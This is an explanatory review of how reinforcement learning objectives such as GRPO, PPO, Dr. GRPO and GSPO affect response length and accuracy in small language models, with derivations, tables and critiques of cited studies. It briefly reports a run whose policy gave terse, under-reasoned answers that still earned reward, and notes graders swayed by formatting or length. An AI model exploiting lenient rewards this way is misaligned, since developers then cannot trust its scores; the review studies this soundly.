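# Reinforcement learning, response length and accuracy in small language models

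## What is counted as length, accuracy and reward

Small language models, here those with about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, often go through a stage of reinforcement learning after their general training on text. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Response length tends to drift during this stage. As scores rise, responses get shorter in some runs and longer in others, and researchers interpret the drift differently.

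*CodeReasoner* (2025) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to predict the output of short Python programs, or an input that would produce a given output. A right answer earned a reward of 2 and anything else earned 0. Over training, mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 and mean response length fell. This could be read as a sign that the model reasons better, since it gets more problems right with fewer words, much as people often explain a subject more briefly once they understand it.

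The researchers cut every response off at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave no reward to those that ran over. The log also has a curve for the share of responses that hit this limit, which fell from about 35% at the start of training to about 5% at the end. The rewards correspond to a rise in right answers from roughly 30% to 90% over the same period, or 60 percentage points. If every response that stopped running over became a right answer, finishing in time would account for 30 of those 60 points. The true share may be much smaller, and the curves alone are not enough to determine it.

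*R2-Write* (2026), on training models for open-ended writing, treats a falling length curve as a sign of more efficient reasoning. *PAEC* (2026), which proposes a change to the training of reasoning models, also plots length but does not treat it as direct evidence of reasoning quality. The more cautious reading is the better starting point because "length", "accuracy" and "reward" each cover several different things.

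### How the training works

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, but it doesn't specifically train the model to give right answers. Reinforcement learning does this in a loop. The trainer takes a prompt, for instance a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes several complete responses to the prompt, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token partly by chance. Each rollout gets a score, called the reward. An update then makes the tokens of better rollouts more likely and those of worse rollouts less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

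In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran 300 such rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with eight prompts per round and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 19,200 rollouts. The policy needs no worked solutions for this, but Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that it must sometimes get answers right by itself.

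A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the expected reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network and instead compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same prompt. If three of eight rollouts are right, those three get a positive advantage and the other five get a negative one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

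GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including the end-of-sequence token. An unnecessary detour in a correct response therefore gets the same positive advantage as the decisive step. If a sound derivation has an error in its last line, the whole response gets a negative advantage. A response ends when the policy emits an end-of-sequence token, so its length is determined by the policy and not fixed in advance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes this point when contrasting language models with older uses of reinforcement learning.

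Leaving the end token out of training can make responses much longer. Chaudhry used a comparison method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct responses. The first version left out the end token, and the share of validation responses that ran to the token limit rose to 36%. After a restart with the token included, 2 to 3% of responses to the test problems ran to the limit.

### Three kinds of length

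A log usually gives one number, the count of all tokens in the response. That number mixes the reasoning before the answer, the answer itself, and whatever the model writes after the answer is complete. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Pens come in packs of three at 2 euros a pack, and the question is what twelve pens cost. Early in training the model writes:

> Twelve pens make four packs of three. Each pack costs 2 euros, so four packs cost 8 euros. Answer: 8. Here is another problem. A shop sells apples in bags of five, and each bag costs 3 euros. Answer: 3.

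Later in training, the model stops after "Answer: 8." The response has shrunk from 40 words to 20, but the 18 words of reasoning are unchanged. The score may also have risen, because a checker that takes the last number in a response as the answer would have picked 3 from the longer version and marked it wrong.

Wu (2025) measured the text that Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote after its final answer during training on mathematics problems. Scores stopped improving before step 30 of 93, but this text kept shrinking without any intervention to shorten it. Most of this text came from a small share of extremely long responses, and responses that contained program code tended to be longer. Total length falls in such a run even if the reasoning stays the same.

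Measured length depends on whether the count covers only the reasoning or the whole response. Many models reason in a marked thinking block and then write out a solution for the reader. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) limited the thinking of small models to 500 tokens. The full responses often still came to 2,000 tokens or more, longer than with a 1,000-token limit, because a much longer written solution sometimes followed the shorter thinking. Counting only the thinking tokens would have made these responses look shorter.

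### Three kinds of accuracy

The simplest score comes from a program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The program gives no credit for a long explanation, but it can miss a right answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of responses by the model Qwen3-8B with three different rules for finding the answer, and got accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The rule that gave the lowest figure sometimes mistook intermediate arithmetic for the final answer.

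Formatting alone can raise a score. In one of Chaudhry's control runs, any response that finished and stated an answer earned the reward, right or wrong. The model's average accuracy over eight sampled responses still rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Its accuracy when it always chose the most probable token fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, so better reasoning probably doesn't explain the rise.

Programs do worst when a right answer can take many forms, such as an interval that could also be written as an inequality. In these cases researchers use a judge, a language model that is given the known answer and the response and decides whether they agree. Judged accuracy is the share of responses the judge accepts. In *StudyBench* (2026), a program accepted 739 of 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B, and a judge accepted another 1,753 that the program had rejected. Accuracy was therefore 11% by the program alone and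 37% with the judge's additions. This comparison treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so it cannot reveal the judge's mistakes.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested two graders on a set of hard-to-match answers. A common mathematics checker matched the true labels on 5.95% of them, and the model o3, used as a judge, matched on 94.05%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if the set contained only answers on which the checker and o3 disagreed. The 5.95% therefore probably doesn't show how well such checkers perform in general.

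When a judge decides whether a response is correct, the response's length can affect the verdict. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong responses even when given the known answer. Researchers can remove much of this effect by withholding the model's reasoning from the judge. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge sees only the question, the known answer and the model's answer.

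Judged quality lacks this protection. An essay or a piece of advice has no known answer, so the judge grades the response as a whole, sometimes against a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain. A reward model, which developers train on preferences, similarly gives each response a single score. Length bias, a tendency to favour longer or shorter responses whatever their content, is most likely to distort this kind of score because the grader has only the text to go by. A longer response also has more chances to mention something on the rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes using GRPO to train small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on open-ended tasks with rewards from a judge.

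### The response cap

Training and evaluation both need a response cap, a maximum number of tokens, because some responses would otherwise never end. A response that reaches the cap is cut off, often before it states an answer, and the checker usually marks it wrong, so evaluation can count long correct solutions as errors. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, under a range of caps. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses reached the cap and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, 0.2% reached it and accuracy was 93.18%. In a further series, raising the cap to 4,096 changed almost nothing, since the average response used only about 290 tokens.

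If training shortened those responses from 290 tokens to 200 without improving the model's arithmetic, its measured accuracy would rise sharply under a cap of 256 tokens, because the responses would now fit, but would not change under a cap of 1,024. Repeating the test with a higher cap can show whether the cap is affecting the result. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) does this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose accuracy dropped when its outputs grew very long. The drop persisted when the cap was raised from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the cap had not caused it.

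The cap also distorts average length. After reinforcement learning in the *GlyphBench* (2026) environments, a model's mean output on a set of reasoning problems fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the share of responses that reached the 32,000-token cap fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. Excluding capped responses, the mean was roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after training, so nearly all of the shortening came from fewer responses reaching the cap.

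During training, the length cap acts as part of the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if a response is correct and no longer than the threshold, and 0 otherwise. This rule has no per-token penalty, but it favours a short correct answer over one that exceeds the threshold. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many correct answers such a rule rejects. They took responses that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written with an 8,000-token limit, cut them at 4,000 tokens and ran the checker again. About 29% of the correct responses then failed, and the large majority of these had lost only the final answer or the closing steps.

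### Where the model starts

Developers apply reinforcement learning to models that have already been trained in different ways. A base model has only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on examples of how to respond to requests. A distilled model has been trained to imitate the long written reasoning of a stronger model, often DeepSeek-R1.

These models start with very different response lengths. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and 477 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The distilled model's wrong answers averaged 11,519 tokens. It was right in 83% of its attempts, compared with 74% for the instruction-tuned model, so the extra length may have improved accuracy, but its correct answers used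 about seven times as many tokens.

Many of those wrong answers are highly repetitive. Zhang and colleagues traced over 60% of wrong answers to repetition in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek-R1 solutions. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times. They also found that when a loop was about to begin again, the end-of-sequence token was among the five most probable next tokens in 87.5% of cases. This suggests that a modest intervention could end many loops.

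A distilled model can therefore produce thousands fewer tokens without losing any reasoning that mattered, but an instruction-tuned model that answers in 477 tokens has no such excess to cut. Base models' responses can get shorter or longer with training. Wu's model wrote less after the answer as training went on, while Chaudhry's wrote longer responses after GRPO, and its test accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points.

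### Rival explanations for shorter responses

When responses shorten and scores rise, at least six explanations are available, and several can hold in the same run.

- The model may reason better, reaching right answers by more direct routes. In that case the text before the answer should shrink, and the gain in accuracy should survive a generous cap.
- It may waste less, dropping loops, text after the answer, or reasoning that the task never called for. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that had several candidate solutions in front of them soon stopped writing out any reasoning, and a version trained to answer directly did only slightly worse. Shortening can also go too far. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which length fell almost to zero and the policy gave terse,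 under-reasoned answers that still earned the reward.
- The loss, the quantity that each update reduces, may favour some lengths even when the reward ignores length. Fatemi and colleagues argue that right answers push the policy towards brevity and wrong ones towards length.
- The response cap may do the work. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token cap and no reward for brevity, and its average response on five mathematics tests went from 5,118 tokens to 3,775.
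- The developers may have added a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward of longer responses. Shortening is then what they asked for, and the open question is what it cost in accuracy.
- The judge may prefer a certain length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base wrote longer and longer responses under most of the single judges that scored it, but stayed short throughout when the judge was a Gemini model.

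## What the training objective does to length when length is not rewarded

A reward that ignores length can still change how long responses are, because the loss has to combine the tokens of long and short responses into a single number. In GRPO, the advantage of rollout i, which earned reward rᵢ, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

For a group of N rollouts, where rollout i has Tᵢ tokens, training then maximises

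J = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

and the loss is −J. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves as updates accumulate. Clipping stops a token from contributing once its ratio has moved more than ε in the direction of the update. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

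Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and k of the N rollouts are right. Fatemi and colleagues show that the advantages then have a simple form:

- right answer: A = √((N − k)/k)
- wrong answer: A = −√(k/(N − k))

If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.577 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.732. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and there are a third as many wrong answers as right ones, so the advantage of each wrong answer is three times as large in magnitude.

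### How the loss weights long and short responses

The factor 1/Tᵢ divides each advantage equally among the tokens of its response. Suppose half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have 200 tokens, and the rest have 800. The table gives the weight on each token at the first update, without the factor 1/N. It also covers DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO that combine the tokens differently.

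| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.00289 | 0.00115 | 0.00025 |
| Right, 800 tokens | 0.00072 | 0.00115 | 0.00025 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00866 | −0.00346 | −0.00075 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00217 | −0.00346 | −0.00075 |

Under GRPO, if one answer is four times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a quarter of the reinforcement when both are right and a quarter of the penalty when both are wrong. Right answers should therefore become shorter during training and wrong answers longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

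DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the weighting rules into one formula. Relative to DAPO, GRPO multiplies a response's weight by the group's mean length divided by the response's length. In the example, the mean is 500 tokens, so the factor is 2.5 for the short responses and 0.625 for the long ones.

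*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The paper starts from the expected reward, which is the quantity training should maximise. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward therefore gives every token in a response the same weight, the reward minus a baseline, however long the response is. Dr. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline and drops the standard deviation, which makes the advantages in the example 0.25 and −0.75. It also divides each response's sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens (1,000 in the table), instead of by the response's length. The constant sets the overall scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

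*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's correction reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. The paper attributes the bias to how GRPO averages and normalises, not to verifiable rewards as such.

The original formulation of PPO doesn't divide the loss by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of them older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

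### The argument for PPO

In PPO, each token has its own advantage. After every token, the value function predicts the final reward, and a token's advantage is a weighted sum of the later changes in that prediction. A change l tokens later has weight λˡ, where λ is often set to 0.95. The last change, R, is the difference between the actual reward and the last prediction.

If the prediction barely moves before the end, the last token's advantage is about R, the one before it has 0.95R, the one before that 0.95²R, and so on. Over a long response these add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Fatemi and colleagues average this over the T tokens of the response and get, for λ below 1,

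average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

For a right answer with R = 1, the loss is −0.1 at 200 tokens and −0.025 at 800. For a wrong answer with R = −1, it is 0.1 at 200 tokens and 0.025 at 800. Training lowers the loss, so the paper concludes that PPO favours short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. At λ = 1, the main term of the loss is −R, which does not depend on length.

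The result assumes that the reward arrives only at the last token, without discounting, that R has the same sign as the reward, and that the value prediction changes by at most ε (not the clipping limit) from one token to the next. The error can then be as large as ε/(1 − λ), or 20ε, and it doesn't shrink with length. For an 800-token response with R = 1, the main term is certain to outweigh the error only if ε is below 0.00125. This is a worst case, since upward and downward changes partly cancel, but the condition is still strict for a learned value function.

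The formula also assumes that the implementation averages the loss over the response by dividing by its length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues consider a mistake. Without that division, the total loss is about −R/(1 − λ) for any long response, so it no longer depends on length. The formula also doesn't fully determine the model's behaviour, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens and can't simply select the length with the lowest loss.

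Fatemi and colleagues tested the argument by using PPO to train a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it always failed, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. Length increased as the loss fell. This correlation is weak evidence, because the loss is averaged over length and so shrinks arithmetically as responses grow. The growth in length is more informative, because longer responses never earned a better reward.

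### A disagreement about Dr. GRPO

In the latest version of their paper, Fatemi and colleagues object to the Dr. GRPO explanation because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number that divides it. The worked example supports this, since the token weights of a wrong answer add up to −1.732 whether it has 200 tokens or 800. Dividing by length therefore doesn't reduce the total weight of a long wrong answer, but it does reduce the weight on each token, which is what Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument is about.

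Fatemi and colleagues offer a different argument, based on the end-of-sequence token. They hold everything before that token fixed and ask how changing its probability affects the GRPO loss. If the advantage is negative, making the end token less likely lowers the loss, so the policy learns to continue past the point where it stopped. If the advantage is positive, making the end token more likely lowers the loss. Both effects would occur without any division by length.

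This analysis is weak because it holds the earlier tokens fixed. A real update on a wrong answer also makes each earlier token less likely, and some of that lost probability goes to ending the response sooner. The effect at any one position may be tiny, but it can add up over the hundreds of positions in a response.

The paper compares the gradients for two right answers of different lengths at the first token, where the responses diverge. If the two first tokens were equally likely and clipping doesn't interfere, the shorter response is generally reinforced more strongly. For responses of 200 and 800 tokens, other factors would have to favour the longer one more than fourfold to reverse this. One of those factors depends on the network's internal gradients, and the paper relies on experiments to assess it. The result depends on dividing by length, so the two papers largely agree about right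 answers.

Fatemi and colleagues also point out that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Dr. GRPO's implementation avoids most of this increase by dividing by a constant instead.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the group about which answers are right. Such groups are common. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight rollouts for each problem in two widely used training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers.

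If the loss includes a KL penalty, only that penalty remains for such a group. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it could not solve. The reward stayed flat, but the model soon wrote responses of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. PPO had made responses longer on unsolvable problems, so failure can lengthen or shorten responses depending on the algorithm.

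GRPO training on eight problems from the MATH dataset stalled similarly at the other extreme, once the model solved all of them. Large training sets usually hide this stall because each batch contains some groups with mixed results.

### When responses should get shorter or longer

If these arguments are right, training on problems the model can solve should shorten responses, because most of the rewards are positive and favour stopping. Training on problems it mostly fails should lengthen them. The shortening has a limit, because a response too short to reach the right answer loses its positive advantage. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make this point in *RL in Name Only* and expect some reasoning to survive on problems that need it.

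The prediction is clearest for PPO with negative rewards for failure. It is less certain for GRPO, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Each finished response contains one end token, so the weights on these tokens roughly measure the pressure to stop. In the worked example, the weights add up to 0.0108 for the six right answers and −0.0108 for the two wrong ones, so they cancel even though three quarters of the answers were right. They would also cancel with two right and six wrong answers if each kind were again half short and half long.

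The balance changes when wrong answers are longer than right ones, which is common. If both wrong answers had 800 tokens, their end tokens would contribute only −0.0043, leaving a net push towards stopping. This calculation assumes that every end token is equally easy to shift, so it can't predict the outcome of a run. But it shows that the success rate alone doesn't determine whether GRPO pushes towards stopping or continuing.

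Fatemi and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty using three sets of four problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The starting model succeeded on 37.5%, 25% and 16% of its attempts at the three sets. Responses became shorter and accuracy rose on all three, under both PPO and GRPO. Because responses shortened even on the hardest set, the results fit their narrower claim, that problems need only occasionally be solvable for responses to shorten, better than a rule that problems the model mostly fails make responses longer.

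### Tests that separate right and wrong answers

Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Under GRPO, wrong answers got shorter at first and then substantially longer, while right answers stayed about the same length or grew slightly. The longer wrong answers fit the theory, but right answers did not shorten as it predicts.

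Part of the rise could come from the model no longer failing the easier problems as it improves, since the harder ones that remain may call for longer attempts. In a second experiment, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the same model on only its own right answers, and the length of both right and wrong answers stayed roughly constant. When they also trained the model to make its wrong answers less likely, wrong answers grew longer, as they had under GRPO. Training on failures therefore probably contributed to the growth. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because it changed which answers the model trained on.

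The longer responses also came with higher accuracy. On Countdown, accuracy was 53.6% after training on right answers only, 65.9% with wrong answers included and 71.4% with GRPO. Samineni and colleagues find no evidence that the extra length improved the reasoning, but their experiment can't rule this out because including wrong answers changed both length and accuracy.

Mu and colleagues ran a similar test on distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They computed GRPO advantages as usual, then discarded either the right or the wrong rollouts before each update. Their main table doesn't report length by correctness, but it does report accuracy under caps of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A larger drop under the lower cap suggests that more of a model's right answers were long. On AIME 2024, lowering the cap reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 3.8 points after training on right answers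 only and by 5.3 points after training on wrong answers only. The larger model's accuracy fell by 1.3 and 3.9 points, respectively.

These differences are in the predicted direction, but the untrained models lost far more, 9.6 and 16.0 points. Training on wrong answers alone therefore left the models less dependent on very long responses than they were before training. The 8,192-token cap during training may explain this. A response that reaches the cap counts as wrong and has no end token, so penalizing it makes the long text less likely without discouraging the model from stopping.

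Training only on wrong answers roughly matched standard training for these distilled models, but it left Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0% on Countdown. The distilled models already solved many problems, so making their wrong answers less likely may have been enough to favour the correct solutions they could already produce.

Other measurements show a range of effects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, compared early and late GRPO checkpoints on school mathematics problems. Right answers averaged 212 tokens at both checkpoints, while wrong answers grew 5%, from 281 to 295. The average for wrong answers probably comes from 20 responses or fewer, because the test covered 100 problems and their GRPO models get about 80 to 90% of such problems right. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained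 with GRPO's averaging.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with the proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Length rose with reward under both losses, so the division by length was not the only cause of the growth. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks. It also limited growth in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so removing the division by length may not explain the whole difference.

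The choice of average seems to matter little for accuracy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO's average and with DAPO's. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, mean accuracy was 35.9% with GRPO's and 36.5% with DAPO's at 1.5 billion parameters, 42.8% and 42.6% at 3 billion, and 51.8% and 51.9% at 7 billion.

### A stronger effect in GSPO

The cancellation in the worked example may explain why the length bias is often modest in GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect on training. They find a larger effect in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant designed to make training more stable.

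GSPO calculates one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. The ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and its gradient again contains a division by length. Clipping applies to the whole response, so a response outside the limits contributes nothing to the update. In these experiments, a right answer dropped out when its ratio rose above 1.0025, and a wrong answer when its ratio fell below 0.998. The limit was tighter for wrong answers, so more of them dropped out. Right answers then dominated the update, and the preference for long wrong answers no longer balanced the preference for short right ones. If clipping removed both wrong answers from the worked example, the end-token weights would add up to 0.0108 in favour of stopping, rather than to zero.

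Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with two different losses, GRPO and GSPO, keeping the data and settings the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 39.2% before training to 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO. Because accuracy improved almost equally in both runs, the shortening under GSPO is poor evidence of better reasoning. The reward included a small penalty for responses close to the length cap, but it was the same in both runs.

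LUSPO multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. A text-only 7-billion-parameter model trained with LUSPO averaged 3,940 tokens per response on validation problems, compared with 2,611 under GSPO. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 41.3%, compared with 37.3% under GSPO. Correcting the loss may have preserved useful reasoning, but it also changed how much each response influenced training.

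*VESPO* (2026) identifies a further effect of length in GSPO, which comes from the geometric mean. If every token in a 200-token response and an 800-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, GSPO gives both responses a ratio of about 1.001. But the shorter response as a whole has become about 1.2 times as likely, and the longer one about 2.2 times. GSPO's clipping therefore allows the probability of a long response to move much further from its value under the policy that produced it.

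The training data can outweigh the loss's effect on length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training of the image-and-text model, responses grew longer under GSPO instead of collapsing. The theory shows that a loss can change response length for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. It doesn't predict how much length will change in a particular run, because that also depends on the problems, the clipping and the lengths of the model's right and wrong answers at the start.

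## Training runs in which small models became shorter or longer

When researchers reward correct answers and leave length out of the reward, small models' responses get shorter in some runs and longer in others. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs on ten base models, seven of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses grew longer in one model family and shorter in another under the same settings. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy rose with no clear change in length.

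The table lists these runs with others from earlier sections. Length is the mean number of tokens per response, the cap is the limit used in training, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Start | Training task | Cap | Length | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Distilled | 8 MATH problems | – | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | Fatemi and colleagues |
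| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Distilled | 8 MATH problems | – | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% | Fatemi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Fine-tuned on long solutions | Predicting what code does | 4,096 | Shorter | About 30% → 90%, in training | *CodeReasoner* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | MATH | 3,072 | 5,008 → 2,749 | 22.6% → 68.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | MATH | 3,072 | 4,370 → 2,671 | 31.9% → 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |
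| Qwen3-1.7B | – | Questions from many subjects | – | 1,264 → 862 | 49.7% → 52.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | MATH | 1,500 | Less text after the answer | Flat after step 30 | Wu |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | MATH, levels 3–5 | – | No clear change | 60.6% → 74.2% | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | MATH | 4,000 | No clear change | 54.9% → 63.6% | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | MATH, levels 3–5 | About 4,000 | Finished responses unchanged | 37.2% → 59.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
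| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | GSM8K and MATH, level 1 | 8,192 | About 300 → over 1,200 | 11.3% → 29.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Instruction-tuned | MATH | 3,072 | 345 → 2,938 | 21.3% → 31.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | Counting puzzles | 4,352 | Longer | 67.3% → 78.8% | Chaudhry |

Accuracy can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tests differ. The MATH lengths from Wang and colleagues are inconsistent with their stated limit of 3,072 tokens for test responses, since the untrained Qwen models average well over 4,000. Either the limit or the unit of length must differ from the description. The direction of change is probably still right, because lengths were presumably counted the same way before and after training.

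### Distilled models after training on eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train two distilled models on eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. A correct boxed answer earned a reward of 1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer −1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 59% on MATH-500, 44% on AIME 2024 and 63% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition.

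The paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved, which is true of the smaller model's average over four tests, up from 57.0% to 58.4%, but not of its mathematics scores. All three of those fell: from 84.2% to 81.0% on MATH-500, from 32.5% to 30.0% on AIME and from 70.6% to 69.4% on AMC. Their average fell from 62.4% to 60.1%. The fourth test, MMLU-STEM, is a set of multiple-choice questions on science and engineering, and the model's score on it rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average also fell, from 78.5% to 76.7%, while its MMLU-STEM score rose from 50.7% to 58.1%.

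Some of these losses are tiny. With four responses per problem, the smaller model gave three fewer correct responses out of 120 on AIME and two fewer out of 160 on AMC. The drop on MATH-500, about 64 out of 2,000, is harder to attribute to chance, and accuracy fell in all six mathematics comparisons. The researchers also chose checkpoints for short responses with reasonable accuracy, so other checkpoints could have preserved more accuracy but shortened responses less.

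The models are unlikely to have learned much science from eight mathematics problems. The gain on MMLU-STEM may come from fewer excessively long responses, or from more answers in the requested format, since training penalized leaving out the boxed answer most heavily. Either change would make the models more useful without improving their reasoning about physics or biology.

The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. The scores above come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some of each choice to chance. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. With that setting, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME, and the trained model scored 81% and 23.3%. Training lowered the MATH-500 score by about 3 points at temperature 0.6 but raised it by 11 at temperature zero.

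Loops are a likely reason. Distilled models often repeat themselves, and at temperature zero a model always picks the most probable token, so it has fewer ways out of a loop. If training made loops rarer, it would help most at that setting. The AIME figures add little evidence for this, since they come from one response to each of 30 problems and the gain is three problems.

### Shortening from loops, prompts and text after the answer

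*CodeReasoner*, whose responses became shorter during reinforcement learning, also started from a verbose model. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a larger model. The fine-tuned model often imitated QwQ-32B's habit of reconsidering its work without learning when to stop. In one example, it kept going back over whether an argument should be a string or a list and never finished.

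The paper's comparison of training stages suggests how much these failures mattered. On two tests in which the model must find an input that would produce a given output, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 45.6% and from 46.8% to 31.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 86.3% and 74.3%. On four other tasks, such as predicting whether a line of code would run, fine-tuning had raised accuracy or lowered it only slightly, and reinforcement learning added only 1.3 to 4.1 points. The gains were largest where the fine-tuned model had done worst. This fits better with reinforcement learning removing endless reasoning than with it improving reasoning uniformly. All these tests used temperature zero, where loops are most likely.

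The shorter reasoning still improved accuracy. When the researchers required an answer with no reasoning, average accuracy over the eight tasks was 48.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full method. Training seems to have removed much useless text while keeping reasoning that the model needed.

For the Qwen Math models, the prompt may explain much of the change. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortening to redundant and repetitive text that the base models wrote at the start of training. They put each question in a chat template, the fixed wording that marks the user's and assistant's turns, and untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 22.6% on MATH. Kim and colleagues gave the same model the bare question, and it scored 60.6% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

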